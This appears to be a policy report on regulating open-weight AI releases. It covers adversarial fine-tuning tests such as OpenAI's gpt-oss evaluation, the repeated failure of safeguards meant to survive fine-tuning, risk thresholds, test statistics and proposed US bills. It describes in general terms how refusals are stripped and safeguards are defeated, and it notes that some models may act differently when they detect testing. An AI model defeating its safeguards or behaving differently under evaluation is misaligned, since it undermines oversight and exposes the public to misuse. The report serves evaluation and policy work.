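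The raw product makes B look more dangerous than it is. If each question has four possible answers, a model that guesses at random will score about 25 percent. Rescaling accuracy as (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75 sets that baseline to zero and brings the altered models to about 0.52 and 0.11, a more than fourfold difference. A regulator writing the formula into a rule should probably use the rescaled version.

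Dombrowski and colleagues present the product as a limited proxy. It multiplies compliance on one set of questions by accuracy on another, so a model might write freely about pathogens but get the difficult steps wrong. A direct test would pose realistic dangerous requests and compare the answers with an expert's. They knew of no such benchmark and thought publishing one could itself be a security risk. A government evaluator could keep such a benchmark secret. The formula is also better suited to testing knowledge than hacking, because a tester can see directly whether an attack worked.

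The safety gap widened with size across Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The formula would predict this if refusals are easy to remove at every size, because refusals in larger models hold back more knowledge. The widening gap also means that tests of the delivered version become less informative as models improve.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

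OpenAI's test of gpt-oss remains the best-documented case of a developer evaluating an adversarially fine-tuned model before a major release. OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of severe risk. Wallace and colleagues tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models for two of them, biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was far from the danger level in that area.

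OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods, which few real attackers would have. They first made a version that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in each domain, giving it a web browser and, for hacking, a command line.

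The threshold of concern was the framework's "High" level, which a model reaches in biology by giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. The comparison models were three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It generally outperformed the open-weight models, but mostly by small margins. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. The altered model's average score on those matched o3's and was about 3 to 5 points above that of DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

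The training improved hacking much less. Scores on professional-level puzzles barely rose, and the increase was within the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In the simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, all the models scored zero unless the testers gave them hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so compliance in the formula was already close to 100 percent and removing refusals gained nothing. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and training on hacking problems did little to fix them.

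Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models, so they understated what those models could do after similar treatment. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others, which is the safer direction for an error before a release. However, they also had limited training data, with no examples of real unknown software flaws, and used fairly simple tools, which could make gpt-oss look too safe. They also warned that many small releases could add up, and an absolute ceiling is meant to prevent that gradual buildup.

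OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. The difference may be the urgent recommendation for clear criteria for the High level, which METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them. The review was still useful. One recommendation was to check a biology test for errors, and OpenAI corrected an earlier version that had overstated scores and reran all the models.

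METR did not test the model itself. It initially worked from a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and records from an altered version of a different model, o4-mini. Recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication and had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A mandatory evaluation would need to be much more independent.

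According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group then concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain. The results contributed to the decision to publish, though Wallace and colleagues say the final judgment was also based on other evidence, such as threat models. OpenAI had compared the model with both an absolute limit and what was already available.

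The results are now out of date. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are far stronger at hacking than any model in the comparison, and a model with better general skills might gain much more from specialised training. Wallace and colleagues anticipated that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Why claims of durable safeguards often fail

Many researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues compared the designers' own test results with those of outside researchers. Designers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps.

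In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined two prominent defences and showed how such gaps arise. The designers of the first had reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after a substantial attack. Qi and colleagues repeated the test with the same model, code and data, changing only the order of the training examples, which they randomised. Over five runs, the defence failed in some cases. The second defence also failed when they varied the randomness of the attack.

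Other small changes had similar effects, such as using different software to run the same training, altering the settings slightly or rewording the text around the test questions. None of these is a sophisticated new attack. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but an evaluator who runs one attack once and sees the safeguards hold has learned very little, because the attack may have failed by chance.

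Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH* to make such tests more consistent. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, some hostile and some imitating an honest user who weakens the safeguards by accident. For each attack on each model, their software tried 40 variations, discarded any that cut the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth, and kept the most harmful of the remaining results. A grading program rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

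At least one attack pushed each of the 21 models above 0.74, including the five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. The kind of training a model had received did not predict its resistance, since the developer's later training appeared to increase resistance in one model family and reduce it in another.

The limit on lost knowledge prevents false alarms. Adversarial fine-tuning can produce a model that answers any request but is too damaged to give much useful help, and such a model would get a high harmfulness score while posing little danger. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20 percent instead of 10, the harmfulness scores rose further, so a rule would have to set the acceptable loss.

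All 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, although Hossain and colleagues also ran tests on models of 32 and 70 billion. The grading program did not check whether a dangerous recipe would work. The experiments focused on models trained to refuse, so they show much less about models that never learned the dangerous material.

That second kind of safeguard looks more promising, but much about it is unsettled. Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing open-weight risk, several of them about removing dangerous material from the training data. Filtering seems to give lasting protection only when it removes a whole field of science rather than a narrow topic. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no sign that this reduced the model's biological ability. Nobody knows how well filtering works across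 many languages or for very large models, or whether a model can piece together a dangerous skill from harmless documents. Hacking material is especially difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Casper and colleagues also point out that enough data and further training can undo the safeguards on any model, so a defence can only increase the amount required. A finding that safeguards are "durable" is therefore meaningless without an estimate of how much data and training it would take to remove them.

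### What the rule has to specify

Safe makers have long dealt with the same problem. Qi and colleagues mention the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers understand that a burglar with more time may get in. An evaluation rule similarly needs to specify the attacker's expertise, tools and time, or two honest evaluators could test the same weights and reach opposite conclusions.

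The computing budget is the easiest part to specify. OpenAI chose a seven-figure sum. If $1 million rents 500,000 hours on advanced chips at $2 an hour, and each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is about 7 × 10²³ operations. That is 8 percent of the 9 × 10²⁴ needed to train the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, and far below the one-third share at which the European guidelines generally make a company responsible for a model it has modified. The regulator would have to update the dollar figure every year or so as computing gets cheaper.

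The budget for adversarial fine-tuning should reflect what the best-funded likely publisher could spend, not what an ordinary criminal could afford, because one well-funded group can fine-tune an open-weight model once and publish the result for everybody. That group may not intend harm. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model excluded a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then releases the new weights. A rule could require results at two budgets, perhaps a few thousand dollars and a few million. The evaluator could save copies of the model during the expensive training and use them to estimate what a cheaper attack would achieve.

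Evaluators also need to know what data they may use. OpenAI deliberately included some biology data that a novice would lack the expertise to assemble, because it wanted to find an upper limit. An evaluator restricted to public data might report a lower one. If the developer says it has filtered dangerous knowledge out of the model, the evaluator should be free to put some back. Wallace and colleagues say they did not try this.

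Skill is harder to require by regulation. The proficiency trials described earlier could screen out weak labs, but even a good lab may lack the training software that made OpenAI's attack credible. The law could require the developer to lend its software and a few engineers, who would work under the evaluator's direction. Otherwise the evaluator might fine-tune the model poorly and report in good faith that it found nothing alarming.

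The model's tools also affect the result. A model that can browse the web, run programs and divide a task among several copies of itself will usually achieve more than one that can only write text. These tools keep improving after the weights are published, so a test with the best tools available in December may understate what the same weights can do by the following summer. The rule should require evaluators to use current tools and make some allowance for better ones.

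Hossain and colleagues' method involves up to 360 attacks on each model, which is feasible for small models but extremely expensive for one with a trillion parameters. An evaluator could search for the most effective attacks on a smaller model from the same family, then run only those on the large one, repeating each several times because of the randomness Qi and colleagues found.

Evaluators also need to set how many attempts the altered model gets at each task. If it succeeds 1 percent of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or 63 percent for 100 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably trigger an alarm long before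 then. Evaluators should report the success rate for both one attempt and many, and say which kind of attack each figure fits.

The last choice is who runs the test. The developer knows the model best and already has the hardware, but it also wants to release the model. Defences keep doing worse when outsiders test them than in their designers' own tests. Most of these designers are academics with no product to launch, which suggests that self-testing is unreliable for reasons beyond money. The developer could make the first set of altered models and give them to the evaluator along with the training records. The evaluator would measure those models itself, since running a model takes much less compute than training it. It would then make at least one serious attempt to produce a more dangerous version. If it succeeded easily, that would be a good reason to distrust the developer's results.

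### Compulsory or optional

The main argument for a legal duty is that few developers do this voluntarily. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues published in May 2026, looked at 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four criteria for evaluations suited to the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none. The criteria are the reviewers' own, not an accepted standard, but the result shows how far normal practice is from what these specialists recommend.

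Dombrowski and colleagues had found much the same in July 2025. Meta said it had assessed Llama for help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats but gave no methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 included a brief safety evaluation but apparently no attempt to break the safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for its R1 model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (November 2025) found no tamper-resistant safeguards on Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick or xAI's Grok 1. An evaluator therefore has no reason to assume that a model will keep refusing harmful requests after its release.

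Cost is the most practical objection. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that an evaluation should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* includes in that burden computing, staff effort and disruption to the developer's systems and launch plans. A developer enters the FRONTIER Act's highest tier at $10 billion in AI spending, and a $5 million test would cost 0.05 percent of that. The same bill could keep a start-up that publishes everything it makes from releasing a model at all.

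The gpt-oss results suggest that a law could keep costs down by first requiring a cheap test of a helpful-only version, then demanding full domain training only if the score came within a set margin of the limit. OpenAI learned little from the expensive hacking training that a test of the unaltered model would not have shown, since the model never refused but still failed at basic tasks. The margin would need to be wider for biology than for hacking, because the extra training made a real difference to gpt-oss's performance in biology.

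Any attacker budget is also arbitrary. No one knows how much a terrorist group or a criminal gang would spend on altering a model, and a budget ten times larger might reverse the result. An arbitrary budget is still useful if it is the same for everyone, because it lets a regulator compare releases. The science is also young, so the budget and methods should be set in regulations, as with the security standard for the weights, but the tests should still be mandatory.

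Publishing the test procedure would also let developers train a model to resist the exact attacks in it. The 2024 experiments show that a defence can easily hold under one set-up and fail under a slightly different one. The regulator could publish the attacker's budget, so that developers know what to expect, while each evaluator keeps its choice of attacks private.

The most serious objection is that nearly every capable model might fail. If the law required safeguards to survive adversarial fine-tuning, all 21 models in Hossain and colleagues' study would probably have failed, including some too weak to be of much use to a terrorist. The law would then amount to a ban on open weights. Testing the altered model's capability instead avoids this problem for models that can't do much harm, since they would pass even without safeguards. But a frontier model with dangerous underlying abilities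 would fail any accurate test as long as no known safeguard lasts. Supporters of the law would call that the correct result. The effect on developers depends largely on whether failure rules out every kind of release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness set by risk assessment, which would leave some options between full publication and none.

On balance, the capability test should be compulsory for covered models, beginning with the cheaper version. Making every developer pay for a durability test is less justified because the likely result is already known. The durability test should be compulsory when a developer relies on a safeguard to justify a release, for instance by claiming that filtered training data keep a strong model from helping with biological weapons. The evaluator should then attack that safeguard with the full budget. On present evidence, such a claim is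 at least plausible for biology but much harder to support for hacking.

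## Turning test results into a finding

Testing a model after adversarial fine-tuning gives the evaluator a set of scores. They might show that the altered model completed a simulated attack in four runs out of 30. The law requires a yes-or-no decision on whether the model exceeds the legal risk limit, and a yes is an adverse finding. To decide, the evaluator has to estimate how often the model would succeed over many more runs, compare that estimate with the limit, and judge whether a model that succeeds in the test would also succeed in a real attack.

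Government testers have not yet had to turn test results into a finding. CAISI could call GLM-5.2's overall capabilities "similar" to those of GPT-5.2 because its report had no legal effect. In a dispute over a release, the developer's lawyers would ask whether "similar" means above or below the limit.

### Absolute thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability that counts as too dangerous, whatever else is available. Companies already use such thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies and lists as a shared feature thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new protections. OpenAI's "High" level, which it applied to gpt-oss, is one example. A legal version might set the limit at completing a certain simulated network attack in more than 20 percent of runs. Developers would know the target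 years ahead, and a careless competitor could not loosen it.

An absolute threshold may bar capabilities that are already publicly available. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments at the research group Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, turned security fixes for a browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. If the threshold covered that skill, an equally capable American model would get an adverse finding. That would deny honest users an alternative but barely hinder attackers, who could still download GLM-5.3.

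It is also hard to know where to set the threshold. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it warned that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing some months later that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level with little visible damage, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which people called Black October. Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

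Those events don't settle where the threshold should have been, because a disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first. Measurements also differ on whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos at all. One American developer found them about equal at building complete attacks, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months before its August release, when Mythos had not yet appeared.

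### Marginal standards

A marginal standard sets the legal limit on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what already exists, instead of on capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way. The standard avoids pointless bans because a model that only matches public weights would pass.

The finding then depends heavily on which alternatives a release is compared with. The report's definition includes closed models, as does the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which reserves the most intensive evaluation and outside audits for releases that exceed the closed frontier. But the best open models have consistently trailed the best closed ones, so if the law counted closed models at full strength, hardly any open release so far would have counted as adding risk. This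 is a further reason to compare a release only with published weights.

A marginal standard, like a relative trigger for coverage, permits a series of small increases in risk that can add up to a large one. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which ten developers each add 1 percent to risk in a month and the total rises by about 10 percent. At that pace, risk would more than triple within a year (1.01¹²⁰ ≈ 3.3), though no single release would have looked alarming. This estimate is about right when each developer builds on the last release, which open weights make easy, but it is too high when developers are only keeping up with each other, because ten equivalent models published in one week raise the best available capability only once.

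Erosion can also be sudden. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study of company policies from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that one developer dropping its precautions could lead many others to do so at the same time. It also doubts that matching a competitor leaves total risk unchanged. Accidents such as bad health advice increase with the number of users, so a second model with the same faults can still do extra harm. A second model adds less to the risk from a determined attacker, who needs only one good model.

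One remedy is to fix the baseline at a past date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as 2023 technology, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use. A 2023 baseline would catch risk that accumulates slowly. But everything GLM-5.3 can do would also count against every later model, so in practice the baseline would again be an absolute threshold, with the same drawback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes much the same dilemma and calls it an open question.

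A statute could reasonably use both standards by applying the dated list of reference models and the absolute ceiling to findings as well as coverage. If someone abroad published a model above the ceiling, the ceiling would stay the same until the regulator gave public reasons for raising it. American developers would be at a disadvantage in the meantime, but the regulator would have to decide that the new level of risk was acceptable before raising the ceiling.

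The LessWrong post also mentions a limit on how fast marginal risk may rise, and adds that nobody seems to have proposed one. For this to work, all developers would have to share one allowance, and whichever developer released a model first each year could use most of it.

### How quickly the baseline moves

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed ones. Epoch AI used its general capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a similar index from another company. The safety research firm Lyptus Research timed hacking tasks against human professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling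 every six months, safety researchers find*. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, used 17 benchmarks.

| Source | Date | Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
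| The Decoder (Lyptus) | 2026 | Hacking tasks timed against experts | 5.7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

Even within one study, the lag depends on the task. UK AISI measured a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks. In a simulated corporate network, the model got only as far as a closed one nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been at the frontier, so its lag on long attacks is probably greater than the headline range suggests. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

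The difference between public and private tests matters more for a legal finding. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, which raises their models' scores without making the models more useful to an attacker. If the regulator built its baseline from these scores, the reference models would look stronger than they are, and a more dangerous new model could appear no worse than them. (Part of the difference between public and private scores may be spurious, since some outside companies that host open models for private tests run them badly.) The evaluator should therefore give the reference models the same adversarial fine-tuning as the new model and run them through its own private tests.

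Raschka's figures show that the baseline moves unevenly. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a closed one released 64 days before. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Ergo would easily have passed a marginal standard based on that index.

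A 20-business-day evaluation that began in mid-October would have started with one leading open model as its reference and finished with another. The law therefore needs to specify which date determines the reference model. The submission date is the obvious choice because it gives the developer a known target, and the developer could ask for a fresh comparison if a stronger model appeared before the decision.

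The baseline may also stall. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that tighter chip controls and new defences against distillation could widen the Chinese lag to about nine months. A regulator that wrote an expected catch-up rate into its rules would probably have to revise them.

A lag in months is a poor measure of added risk because some months bring much larger advances than others. Epoch AI also gives the lag as 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the scores of individual models are uncertain. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 (confidence interval 148.4 to 159.3), and the closed model GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 (150.9 to 161.2). The errors may partly cancel when the two are compared, but an evaluator could not safely rank them on these figures alone.

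### What a null result supports

Suppose a model attempts an attack 30 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 independent failures is (1 − p)³⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is 9.5 percent, so the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 10 percent. At a 10 percent success rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

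Smaller samples support much weaker conclusions. UK AISI ran each model ten times on its simulated corporate network. A model that never succeeds in ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 26 percent, and one that fails a single task five times out of five could have a rate as high as 45 percent. Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten runs, described earlier, fits a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to nearly 40 percent. Such samples are good enough for tracking trends across many tasks but too small to decide whether one model exceeds a legal limit.

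To lower the upper bound to 1 percent, the evaluator needs 299 failures and no successes. That is affordable for some tests. UK AISI estimated that a long run on its network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so 299 runs would cost around $14,000. But the runs must be independent. If they all use the same weak prompt or faulty tool, they will all fail for the same reason, and 299 failures will provide little more evidence than one.

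### How often an adverse finding would be right

Even a fairly good test gives mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. If, for illustration, 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, it will flag on average 4 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones. Only about 30 percent of its adverse findings (4 of 13.5) would then be correct.

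The regulator could require a second, independent test to come out positive as well, or it could act if either test did:

| Rule for an adverse finding | Dangerous models caught, of 5 | Harmless models flagged, of 95 | Findings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive test | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Two positives out of two | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |
| At least one positive out of two | 4.8 | 18.05 | 21% |

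Requiring two positive results makes an adverse finding far more trustworthy, but it raises the number of dangerous models missed from 1 to 1.8. That might be worthwhile for a hosted model. But a dangerous open-weight model cannot be recalled after release, whereas a developer can request a new test after a false alarm. The harm from a false alarm depends on the finding's legal effect.

The 77 percent figure also assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. Two labs that use the same benchmark and fine-tuning recipe will often be wrong about the same models. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, the figure would stay at 30 percent. The second lab should therefore choose its own methods, even though that makes the results harder to compare.

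Screening models before the full evaluation can achieve as much as a second test. If a cheap early test removed enough harmless models that 30 of every 100 remaining were dangerous, a single positive result from the full evaluation would be correct 77 percent of the time (24 out of 31). The full evaluation would still catch 80 percent of the dangerous models it tested, but the screen would have missed a few others.

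False alarms become more likely when an evaluator runs many tests and treats any one failure as decisive. With 20 independent tests that each wrongly flag a harmless model 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. The evaluator should say in advance which tests can support an adverse finding and how many of them the model has to fail. Otherwise it could also search the scores afterward for a bad result.

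### From scores to real harm

The calculations above assume the measured success rate is accurate, but that rate depends on elicitation. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Under a legal limit of five hours, the model would have passed with the first budget and failed with the second. Some models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

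Weak elicitation distorts a marginal comparison less, because it usually lowers the scores of the new model and the reference models alike. UK AISI gave each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks. When it repeated the work with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. This advantage of the marginal standard would disappear if the new model gained much more from extra effort than the reference models did.

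A high score doesn't prove that harm would follow, either. Lambert notes that an attacker with a browser exploit still has to get people to visit a website that carries it. UK AISI's simulated networks lack active defenders and don't penalize models for setting off alarms. The gap between test results and harm is even wider in biology, because a model can answer every question about a procedure while the person carrying it out in the lab keeps failing.

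A human uplift trial measures that distance more directly. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task either with or without the model, then compare how many in each group succeed. This is close to a direct measurement of marginal risk if the group without the new model may use existing open models. If that group has only a search engine, the trial measures uplift over a pre-AI baseline and will make the new model look more dangerous.

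Trials need a lot of people. Suppose 10 percent of volunteers succeed without the model and 20 percent with it, a doubling that a regulator would want to know about. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With 30 in each group, the expected result is three successes without the model and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recruiting 400 suitable volunteers and watching them work would take far longer than 20 business days.

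Benchmarks will therefore have to support most findings. A regulator could occasionally commission a trial on a model whose weights are already public and use the result to decide what benchmark score should count as dangerous. That threshold would become less reliable as models and their tools changed, so the regulator would have to keep commissioning trials.

### Who has to prove what

Many test results will be inconclusive, and the burden of proof will decide those cases. Suppose the limit is 20 percent. The model that succeeded in four of 30 runs has an observed rate of 13 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anything from about 5 to 28 percent. If the developer has to show that the rate is below the limit, the model fails, because the rate could be as high as 28 percent. The model passes on the same evidence if the evaluator has to show that the rate is above the limit, because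 it could be as low as 5 percent. Three hundred runs would probably settle the matter, so whoever carries the burden has the stronger reason to pay for more testing.

*Beyond the Binary* would base decisions about openness on demonstrated safety, which effectively puts the burden of proof on the developer. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, accepts that open models pose special risks, some of them unfamiliar at the frontier, but disagrees that precaution should hold them back permanently. His position has some merit, because a frontier model has no close predecessor in public use, and a developer might never be able to prove it harmless.

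The burden of proof could instead depend on how the model compares with those already published. If it is no stronger than the models on the regulator's dated list, the evaluator should have to show that it is dangerous, because a mistaken clearance would add little risk. If it is clearly stronger, the developer should have to show that it is below the limit, because a mistaken clearance could not be undone. The law would have to define this proof numerically, for example as an upper confidence bound below a set rate for an attacker with a set budget, because no amount of testing could show that a model is "safe" without a numerical threshold.

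The required degree of certainty should also be stated as a number. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. In the illustrative example, one positive test would not meet that standard because it is right only 30 percent of the time, but two independent positives would, at 77 percent. A legislature that wanted one positive to be enough could explicitly require only reasonable grounds for concern.

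Whichever side has the burden of proof, the developer holds most of the evidence, including the training data, earlier versions of the model and its own test results. If it withholds material that the evaluator is entitled to see, the law should let the evaluator presume that the material was unfavourable. Without this rule, a developer that expected a bad result would do best to supply as little as possible and keep the evidence inconclusive.

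## What an adverse finding does: advise, delay or bar

An adverse finding has no effect unless a law gives it one. Under that law, the finding can serve as advice, delay the release, or bar it. Since nobody can recall published weights, the finding has to take effect before the upload to do much good.

### Findings the developer may ignore

If a finding is only advice, the evaluator sends its results to the developer, who decides what to do. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes close to this in practice, though it looks much stricter. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. They could not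 deploy a model without complying, and the bill counts open-source release as deployment.

The bill requires developers to take part in testing before release, but Biometric Update mentions no minimum result they must achieve. A developer that cooperated fully and received an alarming report could apparently publish its model the next day. The department would use what it learned to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, possibly including licences.

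The best argument for making findings only advisory is that the tests are still unreliable. A false alarm does little damage if the developer can overrule it, and an evaluator can report a moderate worry without stopping a launch. Many developers would probably listen, as Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos suggests. According to Stan, Senate negotiators want a duty of care. If Congress adopted one, developers would have another reason to listen, because an ignored warning would be strong evidence of carelessness in court.

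But a single developer that ignores the advice can make a dangerous capability available to everyone. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, objected to the June executive order on these grounds. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, he accepted that "good actors" had cooperated after the Mythos announcement but said nobody could trust that this would always be the norm. Lawsuits are a weak substitute for an order to delay or bar release, since damages arrive years later and a start-up may have no money to pay them.

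### A delay with a deadline

Gottheimer's own bill, the American AI Security Act, would mainly delay releases. He announced it in September and introduced it with Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that before a covered model's first release, developers would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to complete the review, which it could extend once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

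The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations, so the bill's severity depends on what the agency recommends. Advice to warn a few software makers first would delay the developer by a week or two, while advice to keep the weights private would effectively bar open release.

MeriTalk's account of Gottheimer's bill mentions no separate rule for published weights. A first release as open weights would presumably trigger the review. But a developer might pass the review with a hosted model and publish the same weights six months later. The bill also requires a review when a developer deploys a model after a substantial modification, but here the model is unchanged. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap by counting the publication of weights as a substantial modification, and the Commerce Department could do the same in the regulations that Gottheimer's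 bill requires it to write.

If the government misses its deadline, the developer automatically gets permission to deploy, which is called deemed clearance. This protects developers from an agency that is short of staff, or that dislikes a company and never answers. It also gives Congress a reason to fund the testers properly, because everyone can see when they fall behind.

The drawback is that an open-weight model can become permanently available because the reviewing office was busy. Suppose the NSA can review two models at a time and needs 30 days for each pair. If five arrive on the same day, it finishes four by day 60, and the fifth gets clearance without a test. A developer could also use up the review period by answering questions slowly.

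Before 2016, a company that notified the US Environmental Protection Agency of a new chemical could generally start making it after 90 days unless the agency acted. Congress then required the agency to rule on every new chemical before production could start, and reviews have since often taken well over 90 days. US merger law deals better with companies that are slow to provide information. Firms planning a large merger usually wait 30 days, but if the government asks for more information, the waiting period continues until they supply it and for a further period after that.

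For open weights, deemed clearance (automatic approval when the agency misses its deadline) should probably apply only if the evaluator has found nothing wrong so far. After an adverse finding, a missed deadline is no evidence that the model is safe. The law could also limit deemed clearance to hosted access, so that a late agency doesn't hold up the developer's whole business.

### Why irreversibility favours waiting

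A delay is useful because the first test may be wrong in either direction. Suppose a flagged model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, as in the earlier example of a single positive test. If published, it would be useful for 12 months before better models replaced it. An independent second test would take one month, catch 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless ones. The developer would publish only if the model passed. Let H be the harm a dangerous model would do, measured in months of the model's benefit to the public.

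| Choice after the first flag | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 12 | 0.30 × H |
| Wait a month, retest, publish if it passes | 7.6 | 0.06 × H |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

The model passes the retest 69 percent of the time and then has 11 useful months left, so waiting yields an expected 7.6 useful months. Waiting is better than publishing at once when H is above about 18 months of benefit, and a permanent bar is better than waiting only when H is above about 126 months.

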